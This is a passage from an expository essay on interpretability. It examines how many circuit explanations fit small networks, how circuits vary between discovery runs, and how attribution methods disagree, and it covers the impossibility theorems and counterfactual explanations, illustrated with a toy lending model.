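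Testing explanations against more interventions can also rule out the simpler ones. The winning circuit contains every internal node, so it simplifies nothing. In a large network, a circuit that perfectly predicted the effect of intervening on any single node would have to contain every node that can ever affect the output. Researchers therefore have to decide which interventions matter for their purpose, but they may not know in advance which ones would distinguish the rival explanations, especially if some pathways operate only in certain contexts.

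### Counting the explanations of small networks

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) searched for every explanation of some very small networks. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and had learned exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. Several algorithms compute XOR. One checks that at least one input is 1 but not both, and another checks whether the first input is 1 without the second or the second without the first.

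The researchers found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's answers perfectly. They tried to interpret each neuron in a circuit as a logical step, and found an average of about 536 consistent interpretations per circuit, or more than 45,000 in total.

They also worked in the opposite direction, starting with two candidate algorithms and looking for groups of neurons that responded to interventions exactly as one algorithm's steps would. They found 159 perfect matches, including some for each algorithm. Interventions therefore did not narrow the candidates to one explanation here, although they had in the two-pathway example.

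Wider networks had more explanations. As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search began with circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it began with algorithms. No network had exactly one explanation when the search began with circuits. Training a network on several logical functions at once reduced the number of explanations, up to about four functions.

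These totals may overstate how much the explanations vary, because two circuits count as different even if they differ by a single connection. The networks are also tiny. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits, but that network is still far simpler than a language model. Méloux and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

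### How much circuits change from run to run

Researchers can't list every circuit in a language model, but they can run a discovery method many times and compare the results. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, did this with EAP-IG, a widely used method, and closely related methods. These methods compare a normal prompt with an altered one that calls for a different answer. A connection's exact score is the change in the output when its value from the normal prompt is replaced with its value from the altered one. Measuring these scores would take a separate run for each connection, so EAP-IG approximates them all at once from the network's gradients. It then averages the scores over many prompts and keeps the connections with the largest averages.

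The team tested GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks: identifying who receives something in a story, making a verb agree with its subject, and choosing a year later than a given one. They drew 100 bootstrap samples of the prompts and found a circuit for each. They compared circuits by the *Jaccard index*, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number in at least one of the two. The average was 0.56. At that value, two circuits of 100 connections each would share about 72.

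New datasets of the same general kind gave an average of 0.79, and paraphrased prompts, which the team tried on two of the tasks, gave 0.80. Both figures are higher than the bootstrap's 0.56, which is odd because the bootstrap should imitate the variation between fresh datasets. The bootstrap may therefore exaggerate how much a circuit would change with new data.

The method's settings could matter even more. For the task about years, one setting gave a circuit of 28 connections in the instruction-tuned Llama model, and another gave a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only 3 connections, but their answers differed from the full model's on 19% and 20% of prompts, so two very different circuits fitted about equally well. On the other two tasks, the circuits disagreed with the same model on 69% to 82% of prompts. Because none of those circuits explains the model well, the differences between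 them are weak evidence of non-identifiability in the model.

Part of the instability comes from variation between prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact score was often about half its mean, and for a simpler approximation called EAP it often exceeded the mean. Méloux and colleagues conclude that a component's causal effect is a volatile random variable rather than a fixed property. But its average over a population of prompts is fixed, and a large sample can estimate that average well. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 1,000 prompts give a standard error of about 3% of the mean. Even small errors can change the circuit, because connections with nearly equal scores can fall on either side of the cut-off.

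They tentatively suggest that researchers call a circuit stable only if the average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 bootstrap samples. They also caution that instability is consistent with non-identifiability but doesn't prove it, since limited data and approximation can also cause instability.

Later experiments help separate these causes. In *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026) weighted each slope in the approximation by how far the activation moves at that point. Their circuits from four samples of 1,000 prompts overlapped about as much as those from EAP-IG, and often more, so some of the earlier instability was estimation error.

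Changes of wording were harder to deal with. Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each verb-agreement prompt in GPT-2 small, and the sentence templates fell into two groups whose circuits barely overlapped. An average over both groups may describe neither, just as the lender's overall weight on x₂ fits neither half of the applicants. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) criticizes standard methods for averaging over all the examples of a task without checking whether the network processes them the same way. The paraphrases in the bootstrap study changed circuits much less, so the effect may depend on the choice of templates and on whether researchers average over prompts.

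However, different circuits may reflect the same mechanism. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for the task of copying a token from earlier in the prompt. Circuits found with rare tokens differed from those found with common tokens, but the connections specific to one group of tokens also helped with the others. A core shared by most groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance in every model except the smallest. The researchers recommend running the discovery method several times and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. This works when the circuits share a core, but in the two-pathway example {A} and {B} share nothing. If a method returned each half the time, neither node would appear in most runs and the combined circuit would be empty.

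A circuit can be stable across examples of a task without being specific to that task. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, studied six tasks in five language models. Circuits made of large components recurred reliably across examples of a task, but switching off a task's own EAP-IG circuit reduced accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points more, on average, than switching off another task's circuit. The model may need such a circuit for addition, but calling it "the addition circuit" could wrongly suggest that it is specific to addition. EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks also overlapped more (average Jaccard index 0.56) than the circuits that EAP-IG and a second method found for the same task (index 0.23).

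### Does a network have one true algorithm?

A realist would reply that a network implements a particular algorithm, whether or not our tests can identify it. In the two-pathway example, the wiring shows that both nodes feed the output, so a test that cannot distinguish {A} from {A, B} is weak.

Realists can use *causal abstraction* to define what it means for a network to implement an algorithm. The definition requires a map that translates the network's internal states into the algorithm's states. Changing the network and then translating its states must give the same result as making the corresponding change in the algorithm.

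*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* doesn't reject realism, but answers that realists need evidence that singles out the true algorithm, so realist claims require identifiability. This is a good answer about evidence, but the definition itself may also allow too many algorithms. The XOR network matched two perfectly. The paper also cites *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) for a proof that existing causal abstraction methods can, in general, produce explanations even for random networks. A sufficiently complicated map could perform the computation that the explanation attributes to the network, so a realist also has to say which maps are acceptable.

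*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses the intuition that some networks don't "really" implement an algorithm that matches them. For one precisely defined behaviour, the paper says it is hard to imagine what more we could demand than a causal match. But if a network has learned a general algorithm for comparing objects, we would also expect the algorithm to predict the network's behaviour with new kinds of objects. Testing this requires inputs outside the original set, which could separate tied explanations just as an applicant with different values of x₂ and x₃ would separate the lender's tied surrogates.

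Another response is to stop requiring a unique explanation. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* points out that the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of classical mechanics posit different underlying entities but make identical predictions. This comparison fits only explanations that agree on every question we care about. If we care about interventions, {A} and {B} don't agree, because setting B to 1 gives different results in the two circuits.

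*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* takes a position between these views. Researchers may choose different questions for different purposes, but once they have fixed μ, ℰ and D, the network determines which explanations are best. If several tie, researchers should report all of them, not just the one their program returned. Under this framework, researchers can still choose a task that favours a preferred explanation, but they must state that choice.

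### Do causal claims need more than descriptive statistics?

Bordt and colleagues view explanations as statistics of functions, and they extend this view to mechanistic interpretability. They point out that many of its methods, including probes, are ordinary statistical analyses of a dataset of activations. As with SHAP values, the researcher has to say which intuitive question the statistic answers.

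*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* accepts this for questions about what happens in a network when nobody interferes with it. But it argues that a claim such as "this component implements this step" is about what would happen if the component changed, and that evaluating it requires a causal model.

Recordings alone cannot distinguish the two-pathway network from one in which B still copies X but the output depends only on A. For every input, X, A, B and the output have the same values in both networks, so every statistic of the recordings is also the same. Setting A to 0 distinguishes them, because the two-pathway network still returns X and the other returns 0.

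The objection is weaker against Bordt and colleagues' formal definition. They already allow a network's parameters to take the place of f, and the average change in output after setting A to 0 is computed from those parameters and an input distribution, so it is a statistic in their sense. Researchers can measure the effect on a given input by running the network with and without the change to A and subtracting, whereas in a medical study they usually have to infer a causal effect because they cannot observe the same patient with and without the treatment. The definition does not specify which interventions an explanation should predict, but the (μ, ℰ, D) framework requires researchers to decide that before they begin.

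## What a well-defined quantity tells a reader, and what it does not

An analyst can define a quantity exactly, estimate it without error and still not know what it means. Bordt and colleagues consider this one of the main problems in explainable machine learning. In their terms, a statistic has an *interpretation* if it formalises an intuitive concept and its relationship to that concept is clear. Median household income has an interpretation because people want to know what a household in the middle earns. The lender's largest output multiplied by the number of applicants it refuses, 5 × 4 = 20, is defined just as exactly, but probably no one would want to know it.

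### Linking a formula to an idea

Nobody can prove that a formula captures an informal idea, because the idea has no exact statement to compare the formula with. Bordt and colleagues borrow two kinds of argument from philosophy that come close to a proof.

A *convergence argument* supports a formal definition of an idea by showing that several attempts to formalise it are equivalent. In the 1930s, mathematicians tried to define which functions a person could compute by following fixed rules. Alan Turing described an idealised machine, Alonzo Church used a system for rewriting symbols, and Kurt Gödel defined a class of functions built from simple ones. All three definitions cover the same functions, which is strong evidence that they capture what people mean by computable.

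In an *argument by derivation*, someone lists requirements that any formalisation must meet and proves that only one formula meets them. Richard Cox did this for degrees of belief in 1946. Roughly, he required that a degree of belief be a number and that any two valid ways of working it out give the same number. He concluded that degrees of belief must follow the rules of probability, apart from a choice of scale. A critic can reject a requirement, but then both sides know what they disagree about.

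Bordt and colleagues think counterfactual explanations, anchors, error rates and measures of fairness all have an interpretation. A counterfactual explanation answers the question "What would need to change to get a different prediction?" and clearly applies to only one input. An anchor gives a condition under which the prediction will probably stay the same.

Feature attribution methods, by contrast, identify different features as important. Bordt and colleagues call this divergence, as opposed to the convergence on computability.

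Divergence between attribution methods shows that "importance" covers more than one idea. The methods may still have interpretations, just as the mean and the median diverge but both have clear uses. Each method therefore needs its own argument that it answers some question.

### Three attributions for one applicant

The applicant who answers yes to all three of the lender's questions gets an output of 5. Three exact quantities describe the features' importance.

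| Quantity | x₁ | x₂ | x₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Size of the change in output if the applicant reverses this answer | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Weight in the best linear surrogate for all applicants | 2 | 1 | 0 |

x₁ ties for first, ties for last or ranks first alone, depending on the row. The second row answers a question the applicant might ask. The third row gives average effects across all applicants, so it would be the same for every applicant.

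The Shapley values are harder to put into words. When the features are independent and evenly split, each feature receives its own term in the lender's formula plus half of any interaction it takes part in:

φ₁ = 2x₁,  φ₂ = x₂ + x₂x₃,  φ₃ = x₂x₃

For this applicant the interaction 2x₂x₃ adds 2 to the output, and x₂ and x₃ receive 1 each. But if the applicant reverses x₂, the whole interaction changes from 2 to −2, so the output falls by 4, and the term x₂ lowers it by another 2.

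The model 2x₁ + 2x₂ + x₃ has no interaction, yet it gives this applicant the same output and the same Shapley values. Reversing each answer separately changes its output by 4, 4 and 2. Someone who sees only the values 2, 2 and 1 can't tell which set of changes to expect.

The applicant who answers yes, yes, no has an output of 1 and Shapley values of 2, 0 and −1. The value for x₂ is 0 even though changing x₂ to no raises the output from 1 to 3. Learning x₂ raises the expected output by 1 if x₃ is unknown and lowers it by 1 if x₃ is known, and the Shapley value weights the two cases equally, so they cancel. The model 2x₁ + x₃, which doesn't contain x₂, gives the same applicant the same output and the same three values.

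Researchers have made decisions by reading zeros this way. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of which patients should be eligible for cancer trials. The researchers took Shapley values close to zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's measure of survival. A rule would also have a value near zero if it helped in combination with some rules and did harm in combination with others.

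Shapley values can be justified by derivation. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that only one way of dividing a game's total among its players meets four requirements: the shares add up to the total, interchangeable players get equal shares, a player who never makes a difference gets nothing, and a player's share in two games combined is the sum of that player's shares in each.

The proof applies only after someone has chosen the value function v, the expected output given some known features. SHAP with free sampling and SHAP with conditional averages each meet Shapley's requirements for their own v, so the requirements give no reason to prefer either one.

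The requirements also suit dividing a payment better than answering the applicant's question. An applicant who might change one answer needs to know the changes of 4, 6 and 4, but these fail the first requirement because they add up to 14 instead of 5.

### How often methods disagree

Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who used explanation methods at work. Almost always, 22 of them used several methods on the same prediction, and 21 had seen the methods disagree. Nearly all thought the raw scores of different methods were not comparable, so they looked at the top features, their order and their signs. One data scientist described two explanations of a refused loan. Bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in the first and against it in the second, and the data scientist would have trusted the prediction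 only if given the first explanation.

The team then compared six methods on four datasets. For a neural network trained on COMPAS data with seven features, 10 of the 15 pairs of methods ranked the features in partly opposite orders (a negative rank correlation) for multiple defendants. For a network that classified news articles, most pairs put fewer than 10% of the top 11 words in the same position. This second measure is strict, because if one method moves the eleventh word to the top and keeps the others in order, every position changes and the score is 0.

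The disagreement had a pattern. On the COMPAS data, plain slopes and SmoothGrad consistently agreed with each other. So did two methods that take account of the feature's value as well as the slope. One multiplies the slope by the value. The other, *Integrated Gradients*, multiplies the feature's distance from a baseline input by the average slope on the straight line between the two:

IG_j = (x_j − b_j) ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂x_j ( b + α(x − b) ) dα

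where b is the baseline. Methods from different pairs consistently disagreed, just as slopes and products of slope and value did for the linear model 3x₁ + x₂. Much of the disagreement may therefore come from different questions, as it does for the lender.

On images, LIME and KernelSHAP agreed closely when both scored the same large patches, with a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, compared pixel by pixel, had a correlation of 0.001.

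When Krishna and colleagues showed practitioners conflicting explanations, in 86% of responses the practitioners either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as preferring a favourite method, or said they did not know how to choose. Taking a vote among the methods would not solve this problem. Many methods give weight to suppressor variables, as Haufe and colleagues point out, so they can agree and still mislead a reader who wants to know which features are associated with the outcome.

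### Clear statistics are also misread

People can misread even a statistic with an accepted interpretation. Bordt and colleagues give the p-value as a warning. It is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true, but people often mistake it for the probability that the null hypothesis is true.

The significance level of a test can differ greatly from the share of significant features that have no effect. Suppose analysts test 1,000 features at the 5% level, 900 of the features have no effect, and the test detects 80% of the real effects. They can expect 45 false alarms and 80 correct detections, so 45 of the 125 features with p below 0.05, or 36%, would have no effect.

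Bordt and colleagues expect statistics with no agreed interpretation to lead to worse errors. They list errors already found in the literature, such as treating a zero attribution as proof that a feature is irrelevant or, if the feature is a protected attribute, that the model is fair.

Heat maps can have the same problem. *Signal or noise*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, describes heat maps that highlight the T-wave, a bump in the trace of each heartbeat. A cardiologist can see from these maps where the network's evidence lies, but not whether that evidence is the wave's height, its shape or the length of an interval that ends with it.

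### The impossibility theorems

Bilodeau and colleagues asked whether any reader, however skilled, could use attributions to answer questions about a model's behaviour near an input. Their theorems cover methods with two properties. A method is *complete* if its attributions add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline distribution:

φ₁ + φ₂ + … + φ_d = f(x) − E[f(X)]

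An attribution method is *linear* if, whenever the model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both linear in this sense.

They treat the reader's task as a hypothesis test. The null hypothesis might be that the output rises as a feature increases near x, and the alternative that it falls. The reader sees only the attributions and rejects the null hypothesis with a probability that may depend on them. *Specificity* is the probability of correctly keeping the null hypothesis, and *sensitivity* is the probability of correctly rejecting it. Both are worst-case probabilities over all the models that fit the relevant hypothesis. If a reader ignores the attributions and guesses, the two add up to 1. Tossing a coin, for example, gives 1/2 for each.

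A model with one feature shows why attributions may not help. Suppose the feature is income, divided into five equally common bands, and an applicant is in band 4. Completeness alone determines the attribution, which is the output in band 4 minus the average output.

| Model | Band 1 | Band 2 | Band 3 | Band 4 | Band 5 | Average | Attribution in band 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 3 | +1 |
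| B | 1 | 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 3 | +1 |
| C | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 3 | +1 |
| D | 6 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | −1 |

Near band 4, the output rises with income in model A, falls in B and stays flat in C, yet all three have the same attribution. Models A and D behave identically near band 4, but their attributions have opposite signs because the models differ in bands 1 and 2.

A reader who sees +1 and rejects "rising" with probability τ is right about A with probability 1 − τ and right about B with probability τ. These probabilities add up to 1, as they would if the reader guessed. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because income must receive the same attribution as before when a model uses only income.

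The main theorem generalises the table. For any input, any two local behaviours and any complete and linear method,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

provided that two assumptions hold. First, the feature must have a range of values around x, and the baseline must give some probability to values outside the neighbourhood in question, like bands 1 and 2 here. Second, the class of possible models must be rich enough to combine the local behaviour with straight-line pieces elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size can usually do this.

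The theorem doesn't cover the lender's model, whose features have only two values. If a model has only one feature, an evenly split yes-or-no answer, that feature's attribution is exactly half the change in the model's output from reversing the answer. The lender's misleading zero comes instead from the interaction between features.

The theorem also concerns the worst case. A reading rule that works for nearly all models but fails on one pair still counts as a failure, so the theorem doesn't prove that attributions are uninformative about the models people actually train.

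Bilodeau and colleagues compare the signs of the attribution and the slope for simple curves f(x) = axⁿ − x, with a drawn from a standard normal distribution. At x = 1, they find that the signs differ in 25% to 50% of cases if the average of Xⁿ in the baseline is between 1/2 and 1. This range holds if the baseline also has a mean of zero, but not under the stated condition alone. With n = 2 and a baseline fixed at 0.8, for example, the signs differ in only about 2% of cases.

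The other is a set of experiments on five tabular and three image datasets, with ten neural networks trained on each. For a sample of features, the researchers queried each network at 20 nearby values to find out whether raising the feature increased the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to it. They then tried to predict the answers from the attributions. Predictions from SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to guessing in almost every case. Slopes, SmoothGrad and LIME did much better on some of the tabular datasets, but every method was close to guessing on images.

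The researchers predicted that raising a feature would increase the output if its attribution exceeded a threshold. This rule can fail even on a linear model. If the output is w times income, the SHAP value is w times the difference between the applicant's income and the average. When w is positive, the SHAP value is negative for everyone with below-average income, although a raise would increase their output too. A reader could still recover w by dividing the SHAP value by the difference. The experiments are therefore good evidence against a common way of reading attributions, but weaker evidence about how much information the attributions contain.

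This may also help explain why Integrated Gradients generally did better with each feature's minimum as the baseline than with its average. Values rarely fall below the minimum, so the sign is less likely to mislead.

### What escapes the theorems

This limit does not apply to a linear model, because its weights can be recovered from its attributions, except for a feature whose value equals the baseline average. It also does not apply to plain slopes if the question concerns small enough changes, since a slope describes the effect of such changes. Complete and linear methods can fail even for small changes, because they still depend on outputs far from x.

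The most general way around this limitation is to query the model directly. An analyst may want to know whether a small change in a feature can alter the output by more than a stated amount. If there is a limit on how fast the output can change, a large effect can't be confined to an arbitrarily narrow range of values, so enough random queries will detect it. Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that, with ten features, about 20,000 queries would detect a 1% change in output from a 5% change in the features, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the lender, three queries are enough to find the exact effect of reversing each of an applicant's answers.

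The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues limits what a reader can conclude from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity. Later papers sometimes misdescribe this result. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, write that Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the two properties cannot coexist, but SHAP has both.

Caraker and colleagues prove a different impossibility result, which concerns retraining. If two features are interchangeable, one training run may produce a model that relies more on the first and another run a model that relies more on the second, so no fixed ranking of the two can be faithful to both models. They report unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets and recommend averaging SHAP values over at least 25 models and reporting ties. This approach suits questions about the learning algorithm, but not questions about a single deployed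 model.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, Sarpong and Commey (2026) respond to disagreement between methods with a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions, which asks researchers to state choices such as the value function, the baseline and how they perturb the inputs. They consider it usually ill-posed to ask which method is correct, because choosing a method means choosing its assumptions. An expert with such a report could work out that the lender's zero for x₂ averages two opposite effects, but the applicant would still need somebody to translate that into advice.

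Another response is to adapt the quantity to the question. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) proposes that medical users of Integrated Gradients choose a counterfactual as the baseline, instead of an arbitrary input such as all zeros. The lender refuses the applicant who answers yes, no, yes, with an output of −1, and approves the one who answers yes, no, no, with an output of 3. If the approved applicant is the baseline for the refused one, Integrated Gradients attributes the whole difference of −4 to x₃, the only answer that differs. The attribution then addresses a clear question, namely why the refused applicant fared worse than the approved one.

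A perfect counterfactual may not be available in practice. The paper proves that an approximation closer to the true counterfactual has a smaller upper bound on its error, though this doesn't guarantee a smaller error in each case.

### Precise estimates of the wrong quantity

By Ghidini's criterion, an explanation is wrong only if it misses the true value of the quantity it estimates. This criterion detects programming errors, biased estimators and samples that are too small, but it can't detect an unsuitable choice of quantity.

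Suppose the applicant who answered yes, yes, no asks what would happen if their second answer were no. The output would rise by 2. An analyst estimates the Shapley value of x₂ from a million random orders. Each order contributes +1 or −1 with equal chance, so the 95% interval is about 0 ± 0.002. The estimate is excellent by Ghidini's criterion, but it doesn't answer the applicant's question, and more random orders would only narrow the interval around 0.

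Ghidini applies the criterion to explanations that already "sensibly capture interesting features of the model". Deciding whether a quantity does so is the problem that Bordt and colleagues call interpretation, and comparing an estimate with its true value cannot settle it.

Ghidini acknowledges several such limits. The first is purpose, which she says depends on the application, so statistics alone can't supply it. An analyst may want to check that a model is fair, see whether it behaves as expected, study how the features jointly affect the outcome, or increase practitioners' trust. Each of the first three aims could lead to a different estimand, but Bordt and colleagues doubt that trust could lead to any, because they consider it too broad for a single statistic to formalise. They also treat purpose as more central than Ghidini does, arguing that researchers should design each method for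 a specific question from the start.

The second limit is simplicity. Ghidini thinks a heat map is intuitive but an expected difference in outputs is not, and calls for further work to make statistical explanations understandable to a wide audience. The electrocardiogram example suggests, however, that a picture can be easy to look at and still have an unclear meaning.

The third is *training*. Researchers need to know statistics to define and work with explanations this way, and learning it takes time even for people with a scientific background. Bordt and colleagues say that users need the same training for most kinds of explanation.

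### Are counterfactual explanations statistics?

Ghidini leaves counterfactual and adversarial explanations to future research, and says that their statistical counterparts are not straightforward to find. Bordt and colleagues already count counterfactual explanations as statistics of functions. They also think measures of adversarial robustness, which describe how small a change to the input can reverse a prediction, have a clear interpretation.

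The two positions are compatible to some extent, because Ghidini also wants an estimator with known behaviour. An analyst can confirm with one query that a proposed change reverses a decision, but may have to search a huge number of inputs to confirm that no smaller change would do so. An incomplete search can overestimate the smallest change needed, but never underestimate it. Because the result is a minimum rather than an average, the central limit theorem doesn't provide an error bar.

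Counterfactual explanations can also answer several different questions. In *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations*, Amgoud and Cooper (2026) state nine properties that one might want a method to have and prove that some combinations are impossible. From the remaining combinations, they derive five types of counterfactual explanation. Some explain a single decision, while others explain a whole class of decisions. Some identify the existing answers that an applicant would have to give up, while others identify new answers that would be enough to change the decision.

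"Enough" can have two meanings. For the refused applicant who answered yes, no, yes, changing the third answer to no is enough in the sense that it leads to approval if the other answers stay the same. In a stronger sense, a change is enough only if everyone who gives the new answers is approved. Changing the third answer fails this test because the lender also refuses an applicant who answers no, yes, no. Every other set of changes fails too, because that applicant gives the opposite answer to all three questions and so matches any change the first applicant could make.

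Amgoud and Cooper find that nearly all existing methods use the weaker meaning, which matches the question Bordt and colleagues have in mind. Counterfactual explanations are therefore closer to convergence than feature attributions. But the weaker meaning allows more than one explanation. The refused applicant could also be approved by changing only the second answer to yes, and the number of changes gives no reason to prefer either option. If one answer is easier to change than the other, the analyst has to include that in the definition of "nearest".
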